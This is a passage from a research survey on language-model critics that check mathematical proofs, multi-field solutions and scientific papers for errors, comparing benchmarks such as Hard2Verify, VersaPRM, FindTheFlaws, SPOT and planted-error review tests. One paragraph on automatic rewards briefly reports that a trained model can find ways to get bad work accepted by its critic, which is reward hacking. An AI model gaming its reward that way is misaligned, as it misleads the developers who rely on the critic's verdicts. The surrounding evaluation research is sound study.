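| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

The three stronger models found a critical error in 27 of their 50 cases, and only 8 of their objections were unfounded. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, made 20 objections, of which 18 were unfounded. Apparent false alarms are therefore worth checking when the critic is strong, but can usually be ignored when it is weak.

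This could change the estimate of a critic's strictness considerably. GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of the proofs labelled valid. If half of those rejections were justified, as in the sample, and all the accepted proofs were valid, GPT-5-mini would have rejected only about 8% of the truly valid proofs. These false alarms still include objections to minor flaws.

Huang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks understate the ability of stronger critics. However, the samples are small, and the review covered only proofs that the critics had been marked down for rejecting, so it could only raise their scores. Checking the other labels might have revealed valid proofs that the annotators wrongly called flawed, and the critics would have received undeserved credit for rejecting these. Critical errors also include gaps that are hard to repair, and experts may disagree about how much a proof can leave out.

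### Checking self-contained pieces

A critic can catch more errors for a given number of false alarms if each check is easier. Barkallah and colleagues have a language model rewrite a proof in a "pseudo-formal" style, as short modules in ordinary language. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The critic then checks each module on its own, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. Another model call, the calibrator, judges the critic's objections using a written description of how strict to be.

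In one olympiad solution, an early module proves that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later argument uses this to conclude that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since {1, −2} meets the first condition but contains both a positive and a negative number. The critic noticed this unjustified step when the earlier conclusion was written out beside the later argument.

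Barkallah and colleagues ran the procedure k times and flagged a step if any run objected to it, so more runs can only add flags. As k grows, the critic can find more of the real errors (higher recall), but a smaller share of its flags is usually right (lower precision). On Hard2Verify, the pseudo-formal method had better precision than an ordinary prompt at the same recall. After eight runs, the two had found about the same number of wrong steps, but the pseudo-formal method had flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof. Its advantage was less consistent in judging whole proofs, where it had higher recall but not always better precision.

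Without the calibrator, the team counted every objection to a module as an error in the original proof, and the results were worse than with the ordinary prompt. Some of those objections were presumably about minor faults or mistakes made in the rewriting. Splitting the work without rewriting it made the critic more lenient. When it checked each original step separately, it needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as the ordinary prompt found in one call.

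Extra runs helped less on research-level proofs. The team upgraded the critic to GPT-5.5 and tested it on 16 AI-written proofs from the First Proof challenge, in which mathematicians had reported 24 errors. The ordinary prompt found 54% of the errors in one run, and repeating it found almost no more, as happens when runs miss the same errors. The pseudo-formal method found 66% in one run, with a precision of 77%, and 71% after repeated checks. With so few errors in the test, the first-run gap between the two methods is only about three errors.

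These precision figures come from tests with a lot of flawed work. In the First Proof set, 13 of the 16 proofs were flawed, and in Hard2Verify 42% of the steps were wrong. The same critic would have much lower precision on work that is mostly sound.

### What balanced F1 hides

Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed items and 10% of clean ones. If 500 of 1,000 items are flawed, it correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 50, so 89% of its flags are right. If only 50 are flawed, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 95, so only 30% of its flags are right. Its balanced F1 on verdicts is 84.7 in both cases because the two rates are the same.

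The next table adds a more lenient and a stricter critic.

| Critic | Flawed items flagged (%) | Clean items flagged (%) | Balanced F1 | Flags that are right, half flawed (%) | Flags that are right, one in twenty flawed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 | 2 | 74.4 | 97 | 61 |
| Middle | 80 | 10 | 84.7 | 89 | 30 |
| Strict | 95 | 25 | 83.8 | 79 | 17 |

The lenient critic has the lowest balanced F1, but its flags are the most likely to be correct. If errors are rare and a person has to investigate every flag, it may be the most useful of the three, although it misses 40% of the flawed items. When half the items are flawed, the strict critic is a better filter, because 94% of the items it passes are sound, compared with 71% for the lenient critic.

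When most attempts at a problem fail, experts spend their time on flawed proofs that the critic has accepted. Nie and colleagues calculate how many accepted proofs an expert must read, on average, for each valid one:

proofs to read = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) ÷ (p × a)

Here p is the share of attempts that are valid, r is the share of invalid attempts that the critic rejects, and a is the share of valid attempts that it accepts. The critic's threshold is set so that a is at least 95%, because discarding one of the few valid proofs could mean losing a discovery.

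On a set of proofs for Putnam problems, voting with gpt-oss-120b rejected 38.4% of invalid proofs at this limit. Proposing and checking specific errors rejected 70.4%, and 89.6% after the team trained the model that checks them. If one attempt in twenty is valid and the critic accepts exactly 95% of the valid ones, an expert has to read about 13 proofs for each valid one with voting, 7 with proposing and checking, and 3 after the training. These are best-case figures because Nie and colleagues set the thresholds using the test results. A user would have to choose a threshold using other problems, and might reject more than 5% of the valid proofs.

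The best strictness is different again when a critic's verdicts are the reward for training another model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but training could stall or collapse if the model found a way to get bad work accepted. In code-generation experiments, the trained model scored 20.8 when the rewards had no errors. With errors at the same combined rate, it scored 16.0 when most were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones. In training, a critic that is somewhat too strict is therefore usually safer than one that is too lenient, provided it still accepts enough good work for the model to learn from.

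## The same test outside mathematics

A critic trained on mathematical solutions would be far more useful if it could also check a diagnosis, a legal argument or a program, and there is some reason to expect that it could. Of the four sorts of error the ProcessBench annotators looked for, only wrong calculations and misapplied formulas are specific to mathematics. Unwarranted assumptions, misread questions and missing conditions occur in any subject that involves reasoning. A solution that divides by x without ruling out x = 0 and a prescription that ignores a patient's pregnancy both leave out a condition the conclusion depends on. A critic that has learned to check what each step relies on might catch both omissions.

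One argument against using the test outside mathematics is that many errors there are false statements of fact. Suppose a treatment plan notes that a patient is allergic to penicillin and prescribes amoxicillin instead. Finding the error requires knowing that amoxicillin is a penicillin. In mathematics, a critic can often make up for missing knowledge by calculating, as QwQ-32B-Preview did when it tested a doubtful identity at 30°, but it can't work out a drug's chemical family that way. This may be one reason why the models in Wang, Yang and colleagues' experiment located far fewer errors in medical answers than in grade-school mathematics.

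The claim that the skill carries over can mean three different things:

- A critic trained on mathematics works in another field without further training.
- General language models that are good critics of mathematics are also good critics in other fields.
- A critic trained on many fields works well in all of them.

The only way to show whether mathematical labels teach a critic something general is to test it in a new field without retraining. A general model's success in law or medicine could come from what it has read about those fields, and a critic trained on many fields has already seen labels from each.

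### Mathematical critics in other fields

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six mathematics-trained PRMs on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. The test used a sample of 150 questions per field, minus a few duplicates. For the results below, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the PRM helped choose among their answers.

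Each solution's vote was weighted by its lowest step score. Suppose three solutions answer A, with lowest scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two answer B, with lowest scores of 0.6 and 0.7. A gets 0.6 and B gets 1.3, so B wins despite having fewer solutions. A PRM that scored every solution alike would reproduce the majority vote, so a PRM's gain over majority voting measures how much its scores help identify the right answer.

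The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote, then the gain in percentage points from three of the mathematical PRMs and from VersaPRM, which Zeng and colleagues trained on all 14 fields.

| Field | Majority vote (%) | Math-Shepherd | Qwen PRM, human labels | Llama PRM, human labels | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
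| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Engineering | 51.7 | −0.6 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Health | 63.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +3.7 |

The mathematical PRMs helped in physics and chemistry, where many questions involve calculation, and did almost nothing in law, history or philosophy. One question is worth about 0.7 points in a single field, so most of the gains outside the sciences amount to no more than two questions. VersaPRM's gain of 7.9 points in law shows that a better scorer could help there.

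A critic that is merely too strict or lenient could still do well on this test, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change which answer wins the vote. The mathematical PRMs seem to have failed instead because their scores did little to distinguish right legal and historical arguments from wrong ones.

The Qwen and Llama PRMs in the table were both trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The Qwen PRM, built on a model specialised for mathematics, gained more on mathematics, while the Llama PRM, built on a general model, gained slightly more outside it. This fits the view that a critic needs knowledge of the field, although the difference outside mathematics is only about seven questions in 1,900.

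Picking the right answer is also a different task from locating the first error. Zhang and colleagues found that a PRM can be better at choosing answers but much worse on ProcessBench, so the MMLU-Pro results are indirect evidence about locating first errors in law or history.

Mathematical training seems to carry over better to logic. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, had Qwen-2.5-7B write eight solutions to each problem in seven sets of mostly logical questions, and had a scorer pick one. The average score was 56.7% when the unmodified model did the scoring, 61.0% and 60.1% with two publicly released versions of the model adapted to mathematics, and 61.5% with Chi and Wang's own PRM, trained on logic. The largest gain, 12.4 points, was on problems that involve tracking objects as they change places. On FOLIO, a set of first-order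 logic problems, the mathematical versions did worse than the unmodified model.

Most of these problems require few outside facts, and a mathematical critic should do best on problems of that kind. But the gain may come from the models' general mathematical training and not from labels on steps.

### From logic to mathematics

Chi and Wang also tested transfer in the opposite direction. They wanted training data in which the position of the first error was certain, so they built it from formal logic:

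1. A program builds a chain of deductions, and a symbolic prover confirms that each one follows.
2. The program puts an error into one step. For example, a rule may state that exactly one of two claims is true. If the first claim is false, the second must be true, but the altered step concludes that it is false.
3. The program recomputes every later step from the false conclusion, so the rest of the chain is consistent with the error.
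4. For most error types, the prover checks that the altered conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. For errors in the structure of the argument, such as circular reasoning, the program checks the order and direction of the steps instead.
5. A language model translates the correct and altered chains into ordinary prose.

The method produced 20,000 training examples with 11 types of error, including dropped conditions, missing prerequisites and reversed implications. None of them involved mathematical derivations. A PRM built on Llama-3.1-8B then achieved the following balanced F1 scores on ProcessBench.

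| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 logic examples | 18.0 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 logic examples | 21.2 | 21.3 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 19.2 |

Chi and Wang call this a weak but nontrivial signal of transfer. The score is far below the 56.5 of the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels, and a change in strictness alone could have produced it. When Zheng and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B as a critic, it located 32.0% of first errors on Omni-MATH but accepted only 0.8% of correct solutions. If that critic accepted a random 40% of all solutions and otherwise behaved as before, its error accuracy would fall to 19.2% and its correct accuracy would rise to about 40.5%, for a balanced F1 of 26. That is higher than the trained PRM's 16.0 on the same set, even though random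 acceptance doesn't improve the critic's ability to find errors.

The untrained PRM may not have been as strict as the prompted critic. Its two accuracies would show whether it was, but Chi and Wang report only balanced F1 for this test, so the rise from 4.1 to 19.2 doesn't establish that the PRM learned to recognise mathematical errors.

### Signs of an error inside the model

A critic might transfer better if wrong steps had something in common inside the model that produces them. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) looked for such common features in Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced parts of the model with components that are easier to interpret, then graphed how these components influenced one another as the model wrote each step. They trained a classifier to tell right steps from wrong ones using properties of the graph,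 such as its density and the number of active components.

The classifier ranked a random wrong step above a random correct one 92% of the time in arithmetic, 76% in Boolean expressions and 70% in GSM8K word problems. The best alternative methods, which used the model's outputs or raw internal states, reached 76%, 59% and 63% on the same three tasks, respectively. The classifier is still far from a practical critic on the word problems, where catching 95% of the wrong steps meant flagging about 80% of the correct ones.

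The features that marked an error were highly specific to the task. Arithmetic and grade-school word problems are much closer to each other than either is to law, so a detector of this kind would probably need labelled examples from every field. This result is only indirectly relevant to the critics in the other studies, because the classifier examines a model's own computation and can't judge a text that someone else wrote.

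### Training on many fields

Zeng and colleagues built VersaPRM because the mathematical PRMs did poorly outside mathematics. They took 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions that were not in their test and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then looked for the first bad step, with the right answer and a definition of good and bad steps in its prompt. After filtering, the dataset, called MMLU-Pro-CoT, had 84,098 solutions, 56% of which contained an error.

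The researchers checked 90 of the labels by hand. They agreed with 83% of the labels on solutions marked correct and 70% of those on solutions marked flawed, and estimated that about three-quarters of all the labels are right.

Repeating the labelling without the right answer or the definitions cut agreement on the 30 solutions originally marked correct from 83% to 7%. People had judged about 25 of those solutions sound, so the labeller must have rejected at least 23 of them. A general model that reviews answers in many fields with only a simple prompt can therefore wrongly flag many sound answers. The experiment removed both aids together, so it can't show which of them had prevented this.

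A comparison of two smaller versions of VersaPRM shows that the mix of fields in the training data matters. One was trained only on the mathematical part of the dataset, and the other on a random sample of the same size from all the fields. The second version did better outside mathematics and slightly better on mathematics too. Both had seen the same style of question and solution, so familiarity with the format can't explain the difference.

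Zeng and colleagues also tested whether human labels on mathematics help a critic that is then trained on labels from many fields. They trained VersaPRM from a Llama PRM that had already been trained on PRM800K, a set of such labels, and trained another version from the ordinary Llama model. VersaPRM did better on mathematics but about the same in other fields.

VersaPRM's training data included questions from all 14 fields in the test, so its gains show that labels from a field help a critic in that field, but not how well the critic would do in a field it wasn't trained on.

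### High error accuracy and heavy over-flagging

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, used MMLU-Pro-CoT to test a PRM directly on first errors. Their main interest was training a PRM without step labels, from a single label for each solution. The method assumes that a solution is right only if every step is right. For each step t, the PRM estimates the probability pₜ that an error has occurred by that point. The estimate for the whole solution is a weighted sum:

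estimate = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) ÷ Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Training pushes this estimate towards 1 for wrong solutions and 0 for right ones. The most suspicious steps have the largest weights, so they receive most of the correction. Raising α moves the estimate away from the highest step probability and towards the average. For three steps with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the estimate is 0.87 with α = 0.2 and 0.54 with α = 1.

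Jia and colleagues first tried using only the highest probability. The PRM learned to give low probabilities until the last step, because by then it has read the whole solution and can judge it without locating the error.

On MMLU-Pro-CoT, a solution was marked wrong if the dataset labeled any of its steps wrong, and the step labels were then discarded. One copy of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained on these solution labels, and another was trained on all the step labels for comparison. Both learned from about 67,000 solutions and were tested on 8,360 others.

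| Training labels | First errors located (%) | Correct solutions accepted (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 77.1 | 36.4 | 49.5 |
| Whole solution only | 75.6 | 33.1 | 46.0 |

Step labels made little difference, and both critics rejected almost two-thirds of the solutions marked correct. Mistakes in the test labels can't explain most of these rejections. If 17 of every 100 solutions marked correct contain an error, as the hand check suggests, at least 47 of the 64 rejections per 100 solutions were still unjustified.

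The critic may have rejected correct solutions for several reasons. More than half of the training solutions were flawed, and some of the labels wrongly mark sound steps as errors. A small model may also lack the knowledge to confirm a true statement about law or biology, and therefore treat it as suspicious. Jia and colleagues did not test these explanations or report results by field, so one can't tell whether the critic rejected more correct solutions in law than in mathematics.

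The high error accuracy probably overstates how well the critics locate errors. Zeng and colleagues dropped every step after the first error when they made the dataset, and Jia and colleagues' three subsets add up to exactly the full 84,098 solutions. If the test kept the shortened solutions, each flawed one ended at its error, so a critic could flag too early but never too late. A rule that flags the last step in a random half of all solutions would then score 50 on both accuracies, for a balanced F1 of 50. A PRM can't apply this rule, since its input doesn't show whether more steps follow. But the rule's score shows that results on shortened solutions aren't comparable with those on ProcessBench, where the solutions are complete.

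### The same models across five kinds of material

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected expert-checked solutions and arguments in medicine, mathematics, science, law, code and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar based on logic. They asked five general models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) to judge whether each solution or argument was sound and to identify any error. Another run of a Claude model then decided whether the error the critic described was the one the expert had found.

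The medical answers contain GPT-4's own mistakes. For the science and mathematics solutions, a language model introduced the errors, and people then reviewed or rewrote those errors. In the law, surgery and Lojban material, experts judged each sentence of an argument separately.

The table compares the models' rankings at identifying the error and gives an expert baseline for each task.

| Material | Critics that did best | Expert baseline (%) |
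|---|---|---|
| Hard medical questions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini | 34 |
| Graduate-level science | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, with GPT-4o far behind | 74 |
| Arguments about code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet close | 60 |
| Law | the Claude models, with o3-mini unusually weak | 59 |
| Surgery | all about equal | 85 |
| Lojban | o3-mini ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama, all well below the expert | 87 |

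The baseline for surgery is a majority vote of three clinicians, and the one for science comes from a language model that saw both the correct and the flawed solution. Each of the others comes from a single expert.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini were strong in most fields, so a model's ranking in one field partly predicts its ranking in another, but not reliably. A developer who picked o3-mini for its results on science and code would have got a poor critic of legal arguments. The grader was a Claude model, and it may have favoured the two Claude models among the five critics in law. But such bias can't be the whole explanation, since o3-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Lojban.

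Lojban is a useful test of whether skill at finding errors transfers from mathematics to other fields, because its rules are as strict as those of mathematics but few texts describe them. If careful checking were enough, strong reasoning models should do well on it, but every model fell far short of the expert. This supports the view that a critic needs knowledge of the field. However, the models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may know the language better.

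A correlation between fields also doesn't show that a skill learned in mathematics has transferred, because larger and better-trained models tend to improve at everything. Recchia and colleagues say it is an open question whether training on mathematical steps helps a critic find errors in medicine, law, language or biology, and they suggest using their datasets to find out.

The first problem that carries over from mathematics is uncertain labels. For 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of the two reviewing clinicians chose the official answer. The team excluded these questions, 30% of the total, from its results. Zheng and colleagues had to discard about the same share of solutions from ProcessBench. In the law, surgery and Lojban arguments, the experts disagreed on 16% to 23% of the sentences.

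The other is the right answer reached by bad reasoning. Some of the arguments about code correctly stated whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. On these, an expert's description of the flaw matched the reference 26% of the time, compared with 60% across a broader set of faulty arguments. The models also did much worse on the right-answer arguments.

Human critics can also become stricter when they are told to expect errors. Partway through the medical work, the clinicians learned that the language model usually got these questions wrong. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while agreement among the other group of clinicians didn't change.

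### Logic puzzles and tool-using agents

Critics also struggle to find the first error in logic puzzles that supply every necessary fact, so a lack of factual knowledge can't be their only obstacle. Chi and Wang gave five general models 100 of their synthetic arguments, each 7 to 10 steps long.

| Critic | Steps judged correctly (%) | First errors located (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1 | 82.5 |
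| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.2 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 47.9 | 16.0 |

Part of the gap between the columns arises because mistakes on single steps add up, as they do in long proofs. A critic that judges each step correctly 86.6% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets five steps in a row right only 49% of the time. This doesn't explain the whole gap, since Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged steps about equally well but DeepSeek-V3.2 located three times as many first errors. One possible reason is that Kimi K2.5 made more of its mistakes on early steps, where a single false alarm makes the critic miss the real first error.

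The same gap appears when a critic judges the actions of an AI agent that uses tools, such as a search engine. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that 81.6% of steps were judged correctly but only 65.8% of first errors were found. A critic could therefore be right about most of an agent's actions and still point a developer to the wrong step in about a third of the failures.

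## Critics tested on research papers

Most research papers make empirical claims that no calculation can settle. Checking a paper, like checking a proof, still involves asking what supports each claim. But a paper is rarely a single chain of steps, so researchers have had to adapt the first-error test for papers.

### How a paper differs from a solution

Finding the first error is a poor test for critics of research papers, because a paper's errors can be unrelated and differ in importance. A psychology paper might have a misspelt name on page 2, a wrong percentage on page 6 and a conclusion on page 12 that the experiment can't support. The label "page 2" would be correct but would miss the most serious error. Researchers therefore start from known errors, ask the critic for a list of objections, and measure its recall, the share of the known errors on the list. This test has no equivalent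 of the answer −1 (no errors), because nobody can certify that a paper has no faults.

The evidence of an error may also lie outside the paper. An author can misreport a study, reuse an image from an earlier article or describe data that nobody collected, and the text may still be internally consistent.

Omissions are harder to find in a research paper than in a proof. A critic can usually detect a missing case in a proof because the conclusion covers more than the argument does. But a study that measured five outcomes and reported only the one that worked can read exactly like a study that measured one outcome. To notice the omission, a critic has to know what such a paper should contain.

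Many flaws are also matters of degree. A sample of 40 people may be large enough for one claim and too small for another, and experts may disagree about which claims it can support. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much this matters. Panels of three language models judged reviews of papers. The judges' votes had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 on whether a review had found a known error, but only 0.32 to 0.58 on whether an objection to an unaltered paper was a real problem.

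The studies below mostly test general models, which are trained on far more than mathematics. None trains a critic on mathematical first-error labels and then tests it on papers, so they give only indirect evidence about whether such training transfers.

### Errors that authors have admitted

The most realistic test uses real errors from papers. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SPOT from a collection of about 14,000 papers that authors had withdrawn from a preprint server, with their reasons, and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers.

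The dataset includes only papers from 2024 onwards, and only errors that a reader could identify from the paper itself and that the paper's authors had acknowledged. This left 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. Seven of the papers have more than one labelled error.

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Equation or proof | 37 |
| Duplicated or manipulated figure | 27 |
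| Mismatched values in text, tables or figures | 18 |
| Misused statistics | 4 |
| Mislabelled or wrong material | 3 |
| Experimental set-up | 2 |

These proportions don't show how common each type is in published work. The collection initially had so many figure duplications that Son and colleagues removed many of them. It also contains no errors that need outside evidence.

They tested ten models from early 2025 on the full text and images of each paper. An objection counted as correct only if it pointed to the labelled location and another model, GPT-4.1, judged that it described the same error. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1%, but only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error.

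Those two figures imply that o3 raised about 300 objections, or fewer than four per paper. Every objection outside the labels counted as false, so a critic that raised that many would have had a precision of only about 29% even if it had found all 91 errors. The 6.1% is therefore a lower bound on how often o3 was right.

Son and colleagues argue that few of the other objections were valid. They asked experts to review a handful of withdrawn papers in mathematics and materials science, and the experts found only one real error that the labels had missed, a surface area given in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had noticed. That is too few papers to settle whether the other objections were valid.

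The false objections in these case studies came from misunderstanding. One mathematics paper had a gap in the proofs of two main theorems, but both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro objected only to Section 3, the one part the gap did not affect. In a materials paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, 0.006–0.016 M and 0.2 M. The lower figure is the concentration in the final mixture, and the higher one is the concentration of the acid before the chemists added it. The paper leaves readers to work out the calculation that connects them.

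### Strong on proofs and blind to figures

Results varied sharply with the type of error. Over four readings of each paper, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36.4%, and every other model found less than 5%. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 33.3%, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found none.

The models that were best at checking mathematics therefore had no advantage at spotting a reused image, which depends more on vision than on reasoning. The remaining 27 errors are a better test of whether skill at checking mathematics carries over, because most involve mismatched numbers, statistics or materials. The published rates imply that o3 found about 11 of them in four readings, or roughly 40%. That is well below its rate on proofs, but far above the rates of the models that were weak on proofs.

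As with proofs, repeated readings helped less than independent ones would have. By Son and colleagues' measure for repeated attempts, o3 found 18.4% of the errors on average in one reading and 37.8% in four. Four independent readings would have found about 56% (1 − 0.816⁴).

### Google's rerun on mathematical errors

Later models do much better on the mathematical part of SPOT. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, selected the 26 mathematics and computer science papers with errors in equations or proofs, which contain 29 errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%) in a single reading.

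Their own system, the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), found 26 of 29 (89.7%). PAT divides a paper into overlapping segments by theme and gives more computation to the harder ones. Separate agents examine each segment with the whole paper as context, and a final agent merges their reports and searches the web to check for invented references. In a paper on Banach spaces, the single reading accepted a false claim about a class of linear maps. PAT constructed a counterexample, which invalidated the main theorem.

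Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with the 21.1% from the original study, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 21.1% covers all 91 errors, including the 27 duplicated figures. Son and colleagues also report results for 48 errors that a critic can find without looking at figures, most of them in equations and proofs. o3 found 34.6% of these in a single reading, which is a fairer baseline.

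The rerun also used a looser grading rule. It accepted any objection logically equivalent to the known error, while the original study required the location to match as well. Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are therefore not directly comparable, and one of them checked every grade by hand. Under the looser rule, o3 would probably have scored above 34.6%. A 2026 model may also have seen the withdrawal notices in its training data. The gain since 2025 is probably real, but smaller than a rise from 21.1% to 55.2% suggests.

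Jayaram and colleagues conclude that a single model call on each submission to the preprint server would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers. But every paper in the test was flawed, and they don't report how many false objections the models raised. Most submissions presumably have no error serious enough for a retraction, and precision falls as the share of flawed papers falls.

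In two trials, Google offered PAT to authors before they submitted papers to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, and ICML, a machine learning conference. PAT reviewed over 4,700 submissions, and 857 authors answered a survey. More than 90% found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8% of the STOC group and 64.8% of the ICML group called it mostly or entirely factual. Authors also reported that PAT sometimes wrongly called a proof incorrect. Respondents may have been more enthusiastic than authors who did not answer.

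### Errors planted in psychology papers

Proof errors are the part of SPOT closest to the mathematical test. Researchers usually plant errors in empirical claims to study them, because few such errors are admitted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, worked with Claude to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 types covering statistics, causal inference, measurement validity and generalisability.

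Models found nearly all the errors in his first version, so he made the test harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. He removed a statistical transformation needed for a meta-analysis from one paper, and the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure from another. A language model then judged whether each system's comments matched the planted errors.

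| System | Errors found (of 100) | Comments made | Comments per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no extended reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial service | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extended thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial service | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

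The systems that found more errors generally made more comments, so some of their advantage could come from objecting more often. The test can't separate this from skill because Litvak did not check whether the other comments were correct. Some presumably were, since the original papers also have faults.

Pooling every system's comments raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found nothing extra, so the gain came from differences between models. Pooling also gives the reader many more comments to get through. The eleven systems in Litvak's comparison made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper including duplicates.

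No system found the other seven errors, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the researchers' statements about having reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions, and about preregistration, which means publishing the study plan before collecting data. Without these statements, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and kept the ones that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but no sentence in the paper is wrong.

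GPT-4o also had more trouble detecting missing conditions than false claims in PRMBench's mathematical solutions. But later steps in those solutions still used the missing condition, so a critic could in principle notice the gap. If a paper omits a disclosure that nothing else in it depends on, the critic has much less evidence that something is missing.

The results give only a rough picture. Litvak checked a sample of the errors and grades but did not verify all 100 by hand. He also spread the errors evenly across types, although nobody knows how often each type occurs in real psychology papers.

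### Which planted errors are hardest

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison that separates mathematical errors from empirical ones. They planted 3,365 errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics, particle physics and pure mathematics. A language model wrote the errors, and a second model removed those that looked like typing mistakes or did not contradict anything.

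They tested several reviewing systems with different models. The best was OpenAIReview, an open-source system that reads a paper one passage at a time, together with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of definitions, equations and claims. The table gives recall on the 24 papers that the strongest models read.

| Planted error | GPT-5.5, single prompt (%) | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 (%) | Reviewer3 (%) |
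|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design or analysis | 67.0 | 85.2 | 35.4 |
| False claim | 67.0 | 83.3 | 28.1 |
| Faulty reasoning in a proof | 60.0 | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| Small change to an equation | 45.8 | 47.3 | 18.8 |
| All errors | 59.8 | 71.6 | 26.5 |

Small changes to equations, such as a flipped sign or a wrong index, were harder for the best system to find than any other type of error, including errors in empirical claims. These changes are the errors most like a wrong step in a solution. Nguyen and colleagues ran the models without extended reasoning. This may have hurt performance most on equations, since Pandit and colleagues found that longer reasoning made critics of proofs better.

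Some of the empirical errors were also easy to recognise, such as the claims that a p-value of 0.20 is strong evidence against the null hypothesis and that lower variance causes a larger sample. Anyone who has taken a statistics course could reject those claims without reading the rest of the paper. Real experimental flaws are often spread across the design, as when the treated and untreated groups differ in some way that the authors never mention.

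The order of difficulty may not hold for weaker models. Four cheaper models, run in OpenAIReview on all 74 papers, found about 56% of the changes to equations and 49% of both the false claims and the experimental errors. But the published breakdown by error type covers only 8,315 of the 9,285 attempts, counting each model's try at each planted error as one attempt. The 970 missing attempts all failed, and if they all involved changes to equations, recall on equations would fall to 39%, below recall on the other types.

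Some of the planted errors were doubtful. One of the researchers checked 40 by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 not really errors and 5 ambiguous. Some of the doubtful cases were claims that the paper did not clearly contradict, so they were unsupported rather than wrong.

### Naming the passage

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) came closer to the first-error task in *FLAWS*, where critics had to locate a single serious error. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 alter papers accepted at ICML 2025 to invalidate one of each paper's main claims. Filtering out trivial changes left 713 altered papers.

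The critic returned a ranked list of passages that might contain the error and got credit if one of the top-ranked passages did. As in Kong and colleagues' work on proofs, the label marks the fatal error, not the earliest mistake.

| Critic | Error within the top 3 guesses (%) | Error within the top 10 guesses (%) |
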